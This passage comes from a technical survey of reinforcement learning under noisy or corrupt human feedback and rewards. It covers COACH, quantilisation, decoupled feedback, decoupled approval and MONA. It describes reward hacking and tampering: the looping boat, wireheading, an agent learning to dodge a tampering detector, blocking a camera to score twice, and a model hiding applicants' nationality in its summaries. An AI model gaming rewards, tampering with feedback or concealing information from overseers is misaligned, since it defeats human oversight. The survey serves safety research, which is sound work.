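The assumption that errors are independent is harder to satisfy. If a trainer misunderstands the task and approves the same wrong action ten times, Advise with C = 0.8 would put the probability that the action is right at about 0.999999. More labels push this probability higher, just as more readings made the cleaning robot more certain that it should face the wall. The model also cannot represent silence, which trainers may use to mean approval or disapproval. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) notes that Cederborg and colleagues examined in 2015 how to interpret silence in policy shaping.

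### COACH: feedback relative to current behaviour

TAMER and Advise work best if trainers judge the same action in the same situation the same way throughout training. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, but had not tested this. MacGlashan and colleagues tested the idea with participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

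Each participant trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. The researchers told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the best route. The dog behaved as described in the first two rounds, but in the third, every dog took the same detour as the alright dog. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third round.

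| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was the same in all three conditions, but feedback was positive on average only when the step improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. Feedback in the bad condition differed statistically significantly from feedback in the alright and good conditions, which did not differ significantly from each other.

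MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected return if it follows its current policy from the start, so it is the average of Q over the actions the policy would choose. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. The advantage of each depends on what the agent usually does:

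| Current behaviour | Worst action (0) | Middle action (5) | Best action (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Worst and best equally often | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always the best | −10 | −5 | 0 |

An agent's trainer praises the middle action at first and criticizes it later. The best action earns less praise as the agent adopts it, which matches the way praise fades. The dog study fits this model only roughly. When the alright dog repeats its usual route, the advantage is 0, but the average rating was −18.3. The good dog's detour also didn't receive the harshest rating, as it should have under the model.

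Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the feedback f to change the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and π(a|s) for the probability of choosing action a in state s, the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move θ to make the action more likely. Praise moves θ that way, blame moves it the opposite way, and silence leaves it unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the expected update follows the slope of the expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum. If random errors give each signal a probability ε of having the wrong sign, the average update is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, which is again J. With 40% of signals wrong, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to one-fifth of its normal size.

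MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They assumed that the trainer's signal came six steps, about 0.2 seconds, after the action it was meant for. Each signal also affected earlier actions, but older actions were affected less. For a signal of +1 or −1, the effect halved about every 0.45 seconds. For a signal of +4, it halved only about every four minutes, so that the trainer could reward a whole sequence. One of the researchers trained the robot in five behaviours, including following a ball and moving back and forth between two objects, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot failed to learn the two behaviours that the trainer built up from simpler ones.

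This was partly because TAMER can lower an action's score after praise. Suppose rapid repeated praise has taught it to predict a signal of 5 for staying still, and it predicts 3 for moving forward. A single +1 for staying still is below the prediction, so TAMER lowers its estimate for that action, and enough such signals bring it below 3. The researchers produced this effect on the robot, which drove forward after one mild reward for staying still. In COACH, any praise makes an action more likely.

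Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to neural networks as Deep COACH. Their Minecraft agent learned from screen images to walk to a block and to patrol the edge of a room, in 10 to 15 minutes and with fewer than 100 feedback signals. The original COACH sometimes gave one action such a high probability that no amount of feedback could change the policy. Deep COACH therefore adds a term that keeps the probabilities of the actions close together, so that later feedback can still correct the policy after a few wrong signals early in training.

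### Three kinds of feedback compared

A designer can't know in advance how a trainer will give feedback, so *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) compares algorithms under three kinds of feedback. Reward feedback scores only the immediate result of an action. Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches what the trainer wants and 0 otherwise. Advantage feedback compares the action with the agent's current policy.

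They found that the original COACH could settle on a poor policy because it leaves out the discount factor, γ. In one example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 at once. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, so right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH learns to go left for any γ. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum.

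They then ran E-COACH, TAMER and Q-learning on a 10 × 10 grid, with 10 runs of 150 episodes for each combination.

| Algorithm | Reward feedback | Policy feedback | Advantage feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-COACH | Learned well | Learned well | Learned well |
| TAMER | Did poorly | Learned well | Had difficulty |
| Q-learning | Learned well | Learned well | Learned well, without a proof |

TAMER fails under reward feedback because it ignores later rewards, treating the trainer's feedback as if it already included them. Its difficulty with advantage feedback is less certain, since Shah and colleagues note that it did well in other experiments.

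Q-learning's success with policy feedback is less reliable than it looks in the table. The argument for it holds only if correct actions keep earning 1 forever. If feedback stops when the agent reaches the goal, policy feedback is the same as the 1-or-0 signal in the earlier loop example, where the agent earned more reward by delaying its arrival. The tests also used perfectly consistent feedback, so they measured how well the algorithms handle a trainer's style, not a trainer's mistakes. Asking people to compare two clips, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, avoids some of the problem because people judge the clips against each other rather than against a changing standard.

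### Filtering wrong labels during training

Li, Das and Taylor (2024) tested Deep COACH with mistaken feedback in *CANDERE-COACH*. They used a scripted teacher that approved an action if it matched an expert policy and disapproved otherwise, then reversed up to 40% of its labels at random. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Deep COACH still learned with 40% of labels wrong when feedback was unlimited. When labels were limited, its performance deteriorated, and it even lost what it had learned.

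Their method, CANDERE-COACH, adds a classifier that predicts the correct label for each state and action. The researchers first train it on a few dozen labels known to be correct. During training, the classifier compares each new batch of labels with its predictions. If the error rate is 30%, the method keeps the 70% of labels that fit the predictions best and reverses some of those that fit worst. It then trains both the policy and the classifier on these labels.

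| Task | 30% of labels wrong | 40% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Learned well | Learned, but unstably |
| Door Key (find a key and unlock a door) | Beat Deep COACH | Beat Deep COACH |
| Lunar Lander (land a spacecraft) | Beat Deep COACH, which failed to reach the success score of 200 | Beat Deep COACH, but finished below 200 |

In Cart Pole with 30% of labels wrong, filtering raised the share of correct labels from 70% to about 95%, even without reversing any labels. If the remaining errors are equally common among good and bad actions, that raises J from 0.4 to 0.9. To achieve this, the classifier had to keep learning during training, because the agent reached situations that the first few dozen labels did not cover. Adding the same filter to Deep TAMER also helped, but much less with 40% of labels wrong than with 30%.

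These results depend on knowing the error rate and having some clean labels. The method still worked when 10% or 20% of the initial labels were also wrong, but performance began to degrade at 30%. Li and colleagues did not test it with human trainers or with errors that depend on the situation. If a trainer consistently approves the same wrong action, the classifier may learn to predict that approval, and the filter would then keep the incorrect feedback.

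The method also assumes that each action in a given state has one correct label, which conflicts with the dog study. A trainer may praise a detour while the agent is still learning and criticise it once the agent can do better. Both labels are correct, but a classifier trained on the earlier praise could treat the later criticism as noise and change it to praise. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* corrects the reward for known error rates instead of deciding which labels are wrong.

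## Errors that depend on what the agent does, from 2016

Averaging, Advise and label filters all work best when errors don't depend on what the agent is trying to do. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Amodei and Clark, OpenAI, 2016) describes a boat race that was a clear exception. DeepMind (2020) explains that the boat kept circling because it earned a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. That bonus did not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so circling could earn more reward than finishing, as it could with a live trainer's praise for each step. Circling in the lagoon scored about 20% more than winning the race.

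Noise in the score didn't cause the problem, so a better learning algorithm would only have found the loop sooner. The 2017 theory by Everitt and colleagues therefore doesn't treat errors as accidents, because an agent that maximises observed reward seeks out high readings whether or not they are correct.

### A decision process with corrupt rewards

The states, actions and rewards of a reinforcement learning problem, together with the probabilities of moving between states, make up a Markov decision process. Everitt and colleagues give each state s a true reward R(s), between 0 and 1, and a corruption function Cₛ that turns it into a reading. The agent observes only

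O(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

In most states Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged, so O(s) = R(s). In the shower that short-circuits the reward sensor, Cₛ(r) = 1 for every r. On the boat's loop, O(s) is high but R(s) is 0. The same notation also describes wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward channel and sets the reading to the maximum.

Each Cₛ is fixed, so one visit to a state reveals O(s) exactly and further visits add no information. The agent's problem is to decide which readings to believe. The corrections that researchers proposed from 2018 rely on a single table of error rates, which can't describe an error that differs from state to state.

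Everitt and colleagues measure success by regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so they use its highest regret over all the environments it might face.

### Two worlds with the same readings

If any true reward and any corruption function are possible, every world has a mirror image in which good and bad states change places. The mirror world replaces R(s) with 1 − R(s) and Cₛ(r) with Cₛ(1 − r). Its reading is Cₛ(1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals Cₛ(R(s)), the reading in the original world.

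The agent sees the same readings in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it averages a true reward of G per step in the original, it averages 1 − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest averages that any policy can reach in the original. The agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror image the best policy averages 1 − m, so the agent's regret is (1 − m) − (1 − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more.

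With M = 0.9 and m = 0.1, for example, an agent that averages 0.8 has a regret of 0.1, but in the mirror image its regret is 0.7. The lowest regret it can guarantee in both cases is 0.4, half that of the worst possible policy. Everitt and colleagues call this result a no-free-lunch theorem. A house robot might suspect the shower's reading and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out from its readings alone that the reward for cakes is the false one.

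### A few corrupt states are enough

The theorem is not surprising, because if any corruption is possible, the readings carry no information about the true reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore limited the number of errors. They did not limit the size of each error, because that would exclude the shower, where the reading is 1 and the true reward is close to 0. Some states may be safe, meaning that the designers have made sure their readings are correct, and at most q of the remaining n risky states are corrupt. They also assumed an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common.

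Even then, two corrupt states can be enough to leave the agent with little true reward. Suppose there are ten risky states with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and the agent can move between them freely. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the state that reads 1.0. But that state may have a true reward of 0.1, while the state that reads 0.1 has a true reward of 1.0 and the other eight readings are correct. The agent then gets 0.9 less than it could at every step. With n risky states, the average regret in such a world is 1 − 1/n.

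A Bayesian agent that allows for corruption can have the same regret. It starts with beliefs about which worlds are likely, treats the readings as evidence, and maximises the expected true reward. After it has visited all ten states, it can learn nothing more and must choose a state based on its beliefs. If it distrusts perfect scores and prefers the state that reads 0.9, there is a world with the same ten readings in which that state is worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 is worth 1.0.

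This is a worst-case result. An agent with accurate beliefs about corruption would do as well on average as the readings allow. But designers rarely have accurate knowledge of the corruption, and in the boat race and shower examples, the false readings occurred in the same states the agent was trying to reach.

### Choosing at random among good options

Both agents in the ten-state example fail because they settle on one predictable state. Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, means choosing at random among good options instead of taking the best. In Everitt and colleagues' simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with a reading of at least δ, and stays there.

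With δ = 0.55, five of the ten states qualify. If the state that reads 1.0 is really worth 0.1, the five are worth 0.62 on average, so the expected regret falls from 0.9 to 0.38. But when every reading is correct, the agent averages a reward of 0.8 instead of 1.0.

For the general guarantee, suppose all n states are risky and at least (1 − δ)n of them have a true reward of δ or more. At most q of the states on the agent's list are corrupt, so its expected true reward is at least

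δ · [1 − q / ((1 − δ)n)]

Raising δ increases the reward from an uncorrupted state but shortens the list, which makes a corrupt pick more likely. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), and the average regret is then at most

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

The agent has to randomise over outcomes, not just actions. Suppose one of ten buttons leads to an uncorrupted state with a reward of almost 1, and the other nine lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. If an agent occasionally presses a random button, nine out of ten of those presses still lead to the corrupt state. A quantiliser picks at random between the two states, so it has an even chance of choosing the good one.

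Everitt and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. One corrupt tile had a reading of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared quantilisers with Q-learning and with softmax Q-learning, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. Each figure is the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

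| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With four goal tiles, Q-learning and all three quantilisers had an average observed reward of about 0.92, so they could not be told apart by that number alone. The quantilisers' results varied widely between runs because they depended on which tile the agent picked. With one goal tile and δ = 0.8, the average was far below the 0.45 that an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile would give. The guarantee did not cover these grids, where few tiles had high rewards.

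In most tasks an agent can't stay in one state and keep collecting reward, so Everitt and colleagues also defined a quantiliser that samples whole policies. These policies must get their rewards from separate sets of states. Otherwise, the sample could consist of many routes to the same corrupt state. The researchers describe this version as unsuitable for practical use, and its guarantee is often weak. For the boat race, they speculate that giving up about 20% of the observed reward would let the agent choose among many winning policies.

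### Quantilising human behaviour

Taylor's original version starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions people take. The agent ranks these actions by the stated objective and draws from the top fraction p. No action becomes more than 1/p times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/p times as high. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), drawing from the top 10% does at most ten times as much expected harm as following the trusted distribution. If people cause a market crash with one trade in a million, an agent that draws from their top 1% of trades will cause one with at most one trade in 10,000.

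The bound applies to each choice separately, so three choices in a row with p = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence of three actions 1,000 times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from or how to choose p. Lowering p may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails.

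The direction of the error also matters. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) proved that quantilisation gives the best guarantee when the objective can underrate an action only by a limited amount, even if it can overrate one without limit. If only overrating is limited, either imitating people or maximising the objective gives a better guarantee.

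Carey then tested quantilisers on three games with a faulty objective. In Mountain Car, the agent earned reward for being far to the right, so the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximiser fell over. In Video Pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it scored points indefinitely. Quantilisers trained on human play achieved a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three games. However, only the strictest quantiliser in Hopper did substantially better than plain imitation of the same players, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball.

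A similar bound holds for best-of-N, where a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. If an answer has probability x of appearing in a single attempt, it appears among N attempts with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᴺ, which is at most Nx. Best-of-N therefore makes no answer more than N times as likely, the same limit as for a quantiliser with p = 1/N. If a bad answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in a single attempt and always gets the top score, best-of-N picks it about 0.16% of the time with N = 16 and 63% of the time with N = 10,000.

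*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual answers to make best-of-N harder to exploit. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the number of answers from a Poisson distribution. This comes close to the best possible trade-off between scoring high and staying near the original model, with only one setting to tune.

### Judging a state from elsewhere

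Quantilisation limits the damage from false readings but does not identify them. The agent needs more information to do that. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot never receives evidence against the shower's reading.

Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled if the agent can learn the reward of one state while it is in another. In state s, the agent receives a reading Oₛ(s′) for a randomly chosen state s′, or a blank if s offers no information about s′. They assume that corruption depends on the agent's current state, not on the state it is learning about. For example, the short circuit may corrupt everything the robot hears in the shower, but a person can still tell it the reward for showering when it is in the kitchen.

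Their simplest example has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. Each pair in the table gives the rewards of state 1 and state 2, and a dash marks a blank.

| Feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, the agent gets the reward pair (0, 1) in both states. This pair must be correct, because it could be wrong only if both states were corrupt, and at most one is assumed to be. With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), since that would make both readings false.

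Two viewpoints are enough here because they agree. If state 1 gave (0, 1) and state 2 gave (1, 1), the agent could not tell which to believe. Everitt and colleagues proved that the agent can always learn the true rewards if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q states, the majority is correct because at most q readings are false. The proof guarantees only that learning takes a finite time. The upper limit it gives for a five-by-five grid with five actions is nearly 10¹⁷ steps, although real learning would be much faster.

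Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if there is no corruption. An agent that learns values from stories can meet them because it may hear about any state in many different places. An agent that returns to the laboratory for a careful human evaluation can also meet them. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the reward from a person's actions, is a borderline case. The agent sees only what the person does in the current state, so if it consistently misreads their actions there, it may wrongly conclude that they like being there.

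Other restrictions can make the problem solvable. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) considers corruption that makes the observed reward jump sharply between neighbouring states. Its algorithm detected the corrupt states in two simple grid worlds and learned the best policy. The algorithm would not help if the observed reward rose gradually towards a falsely high value.

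### Raters as a decoupled channel

A rater who judges recorded clips, as in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, provides decoupled feedback. Such a rater would watch the robot in the shower from an office, which serves as a safe state because the short circuit has no effect there. A reward model trained on these judgements can give the shower a low score even while the robot's own sensor reads the maximum.

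This doesn't correct a rater's consistent mistakes. If a rater mistakes a gripper in front of a cup for a successful grasp, the mistake depends on the clip, so the rater will make it wherever they watch the clip. Asking more raters helps only if their errors differ. If three raters each misjudge a clip 10% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, but if all three share the misunderstanding, the majority is wrong whenever a clip shows that scene. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every source gives the same false information, and suggest that human irrationality needs different assumptions.

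*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened. A policy that is optimal according to their ratings but not according to the true reward must differ from a truly optimal policy in at least one of two ways, neither of which requires tampering with a sensor. It makes the raters overestimate it more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or it sacrifices true reward to show them how well it is doing, which the paper calls overjustification.

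### Decoupled approval

The 2017 theory assumes the corruption function never changes. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when an agent can alter it, for example by tampering with the device that delivers the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that isolating or encrypting the reward won't be enough against a sufficiently capable agent, and looks for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

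Uesato, Kumar and colleagues developed one such design in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, called the query. The supervisor's approval h(s, k) rates how good the query k would be in state s, including its long-term effects. The agent therefore ignores future feedback, as in TAMER, and updates its policy only on the approval for the query.

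Suppose working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next feedback. An ordinary agent observes 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If a decoupled agent carries out each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either query, so working averages 6 and tampering averages 5. The error no longer depends on which action the agent asks about, so it is now noise that averaging can remove. This noise has a standard deviation of 5, so ranking the actions correctly with 95% confidence would take about 135 queries about each.

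The general argument uses the same kind of policy update as COACH. If c is the amount that tampering adds, the average update is proportional to

E[(h(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k|s)] = E[h(s, k) ∇ log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k|s)]

The agent draws the two actions independently, so the two factors in the last term can be averaged separately. The average of ∇ log π(k|s) over the policy's own choices is always zero, since making some actions more likely makes others less likely. The last term is therefore zero, which leaves the update the agent would have made without tampering.

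This requires tampering to add the same amount to every query. Suppose it adds 10 only to queries about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability x. Tampering then earns 10x on average and working earns 1, so learning suppresses tampering when x is below 10% and reinforces it when x is above 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work if tampering stays rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

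They tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so an agent can tamper with the feedback by moving a block. In the task below, the agent collected apples and unlocked a door to reach a larger apple. The supervisor was a network trained with access to the true rewards, and its feedback included no penalty for tampering.

| Algorithm | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
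|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs the blocks by accident. Most of the improvement came from learning from approval without planning ahead. Those agents tampered when they happened to come across the blocks but didn't seek them out. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

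The detector caught every case of tampering by a standard agent that had trained without it. An agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes. As with the cleaning robot's camera, an error rate measured beforehand was no longer accurate once the policy had changed.

Decoupled approval may be harder to use with people, who would have to judge actions they never see the agent carry out. The agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than a person could supervise. *REALab* (2020) notes that tampering is less likely in its environment than in the real world because the blocks play little part in the task.

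### Tampering over several steps

An agent can also set up a false reward several steps in advance. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied this in a grid world where the agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 per box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

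Ordinary reinforcement learning finds this plan because the reward for the second box raises the estimated value of the earlier move that blocked the camera. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward and no credit from the overseer, so the agent learns to push in one box. However, the agent also can't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't see its value.

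The prediction must not depend on what happens afterwards. In another test, a language model summarized loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loans using only the summaries. The test was designed so that nationality predicted the correct decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its wording, whereas MONA did not. But when Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the result as MONA's approval signal, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries.

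MONA doesn't address errors in judging a single action, so it would still reward an answer that flatters the user if the overseer prefers it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the exact approval in the grid world with predictions from small trained classifiers. The best version never blocked the camera to score twice, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original MONA results. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original trained for about a million. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the lack of cheating may only reflect weak training.

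## Correcting rewards with known error rates, from 2018

Everitt and colleagues showed that an agent can't recover the true reward if any corruption is possible. In 2018, Wang and colleagues made the problem easier by assuming that errors are random and that each true reward has a fixed chance of producing each observed reward. If the designer knows those chances, they can use simple arithmetic to convert the observed rewards into numbers that are correct on average.

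### From noisy labels to noisy rewards

The arithmetic comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels*, a 2013 paper by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues about programs that learn to sort items into two classes from examples, some of which are mislabeled. They allowed each class to have a different error rate. For example, raters might miss 30% of spam but wrongly flag only 10% of ordinary mail.

Such a program learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures how badly its prediction fits the label. Natarajan and colleagues replaced the loss for each label with a weighted combination of the losses for that label and the opposite one. They chose the weights so that the new loss, averaged over the possible labelling errors, equals the loss for the correct label. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels wrong, their methods classified over 88% of items correctly.

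Wang and colleagues did the same with rewards. Suppose the true reward is either 0 or 1. Bad behaviour receives an observed reward of 1 with probability FPR, so its average is FPR. Good behaviour receives a 1 with probability 1 − FNR, which is the same as FPR + J. One formula covers both cases:

average observed reward = FPR + J × true reward

Solving it for the true reward gives the correction:

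corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3, J is 0.6. An observed reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and an observed reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.6 ≈ −0.17.

| True reward | Chance of receiving 1.5 | Chance of receiving −0.17 | Average corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.05 − 0.05 = 1 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.15 − 0.15 = 0 |

The corrected rewards are right on average, although each one is wrong. A good action, for example, receives either 1.5 or −0.17 instead of 1. Correct averages are enough for Q-learning to find the best policy. Researchers later applied the same correction to preference labels and to language models that train on groups of answers.

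### More than two reward levels

With more than two levels, the error rates form a confusion matrix C. Its entry cⱼₖ is the probability that the true reward Rⱼ produces the observed reward Rₖ, so each row adds up to 1. The designer needs a corrected reward R̂ₖ for each observed level, chosen so that the average comes out right for every true level:

Rⱼ = cⱼ₀R̂₀ + cⱼ₁R̂₁ + cⱼ₂R̂₂ + …

This gives one linear equation per level. In matrix form, the solution is R̂ = C⁻¹R, where C is the confusion matrix.

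Take the cleaning robot, with true rewards of 1.0 for mopping, 0.6 for sweeping and 0 for facing the wall. Suppose its sensor reads one level too low in 20% of cases:

| True reward | Observed 0 | Observed 0.6 | Observed 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

From the first row, the corrected value for an observed 0 is 0. In the second row, 0.8 times the corrected value for 0.6 must equal 0.6, so that value is 0.75. In the third row, 0.2 × 0.75 plus 0.8 times the last corrected value must equal 1, so that value is about 1.06.

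No solution exists if the matrix has no inverse. For example, if mopping and sweeping produced the same mix of readings, no calculation could tell them apart. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each interval as a level. Narrower intervals are more precise but require finding more error rates. With 17 intervals, the matrix has 289 entries.

### The cost in samples

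Dividing by J magnifies the noise and the signal in the same proportion, so good and bad behaviour remain as hard to tell apart as before. In the two-level example, the correction raises the standard deviation of rewards for good behaviour from 0.46 to 0.76, and the gap between the average rewards for good and bad behaviour from 0.6 to 1.

Wang and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of samples that a version of Q-learning needs with corrected rewards. The limit is larger than the one for true rewards by a factor of about 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the confusion matrix. For a yes-or-no reward the determinant is

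(1 − FPR)(1 − FNR) − FPR × FNR = 1 − FPR − FNR = J

so the agent needs up to 1/J² times as many samples. The factor is 2.8 when J is 0.6, 25 when J is 0.2 and 100 when J is 0.1. The halving sensor in the cleaning example had the same cost, since halving the gap quadrupled the number of trials.

At J = 0 the formula divides by zero, because good and bad behaviour produce the same readings. If J is negative, the observed rewards rank behaviour in reverse, and dividing by J restores the correct order. Wang and colleagues also suggest using a weighted average of the observed and corrected rewards, which fluctuates less than the corrected rewards alone but keeps some of the bias.

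### When random errors change the best policy

For a single choice with a single reward, the correction makes no difference to the ranking as long as J is positive. Subtracting the same number from every reward and dividing by another leaves the best action where it was. But most agents collect rewards over many steps, and the false positives add up. Without discounting, an episode of T steps has

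average observed return = FPR × T + J × true return

The first term is the same for every policy if all episodes have the same length, but an agent that can make episodes longer can earn more reward by doing so.

Suppose an agent can either finish a task in 5 steps, with a true reward of 1 on the last step and 0 on the others, or idle for 50 steps, with a true reward of 0 throughout. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0, the observed rewards total 4 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.4 on average for finishing and 50 × 0.1 = 5 for idling, so the agent learns to idle. The correction leaves an observed 1 unchanged and replaces an observed 0 with −0.11. The average totals are then 1 for finishing and 0 for idling.

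These errors are random, but they still change the best policy. Discounting reduces the problem by making late rewards count less. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing earns 1.00 and idling 0.995. With a factor of 0.99, idling again earns much more, about 3.95 compared with 1.35 for finishing.

False negatives have the opposite effect in tasks where the agent should keep an episode going. If a sensor sometimes reports a penalty instead of a reward, a long, successful episode collects more of these penalties than a short, failed one.

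### Tests on control tasks and Atari games

Wang and colleagues tested this case in CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200 steps. They randomly replaced the reward with −1 with probability ω, which makes the average observed reward per step 1 − 2ω. When ω is 0.3, the average is 0.4, so keeping the pole up longer still increases the expected total reward. When ω is 0.7, the average is −0.4, so balancing for 200 steps earns −80 on average, while dropping the pole after 10 steps earns −4.

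The results at 0.3 and 0.7 differ as this calculation predicts. At 0.3, four of the five algorithms still scored between 135 and 173 out of a possible 200 without correction. At 0.7, most dropped the pole almost at once. The table gives the average scores at 0.7.

| Algorithm | No correction | Averaging only | Correction, known rates | Correction, estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 56.6 | 71.1 | 177.6 | 172.1 |
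| Cross-entropy method | 19.2 | 16.1 | 87.1 | 83.0 |
| SARSA | 12.6 | 13.2 | 151.4 | 174.4 |
| DQN | 17.2 | 15.6 | 185.8 | 189.3 |
| Dueling DQN | 11.8 | 14.7 | 195.2 | 191.3 |

The second column shows a simple form of the noise reduction that Romoff and colleagues proposed, which averages rewards over sequences of 100. It barely helped, because these rewards average −0.4, and a steadier reward of −0.4 still gives the agent an incentive to drop the pole. Adding averaging to the correction raised the scores of four algorithms by 3 to 10 points and lowered the score of the fifth by 3.5.

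In Pendulum, the agent has to hold a pendulum upright, and its reward lies between about −16 and 0. Wang and colleagues divided this range into 17 intervals and tried two algorithms, NAF and DDPG. For NAF, correcting the rewards with known error rates raised the score from −4.48 to −0.89 at a noise level of 0.1, and from −7.35 to −2.26 at 0.7. DDPG gained much less at low noise levels. At 0.1, its score rose from −1.03 to −0.87.

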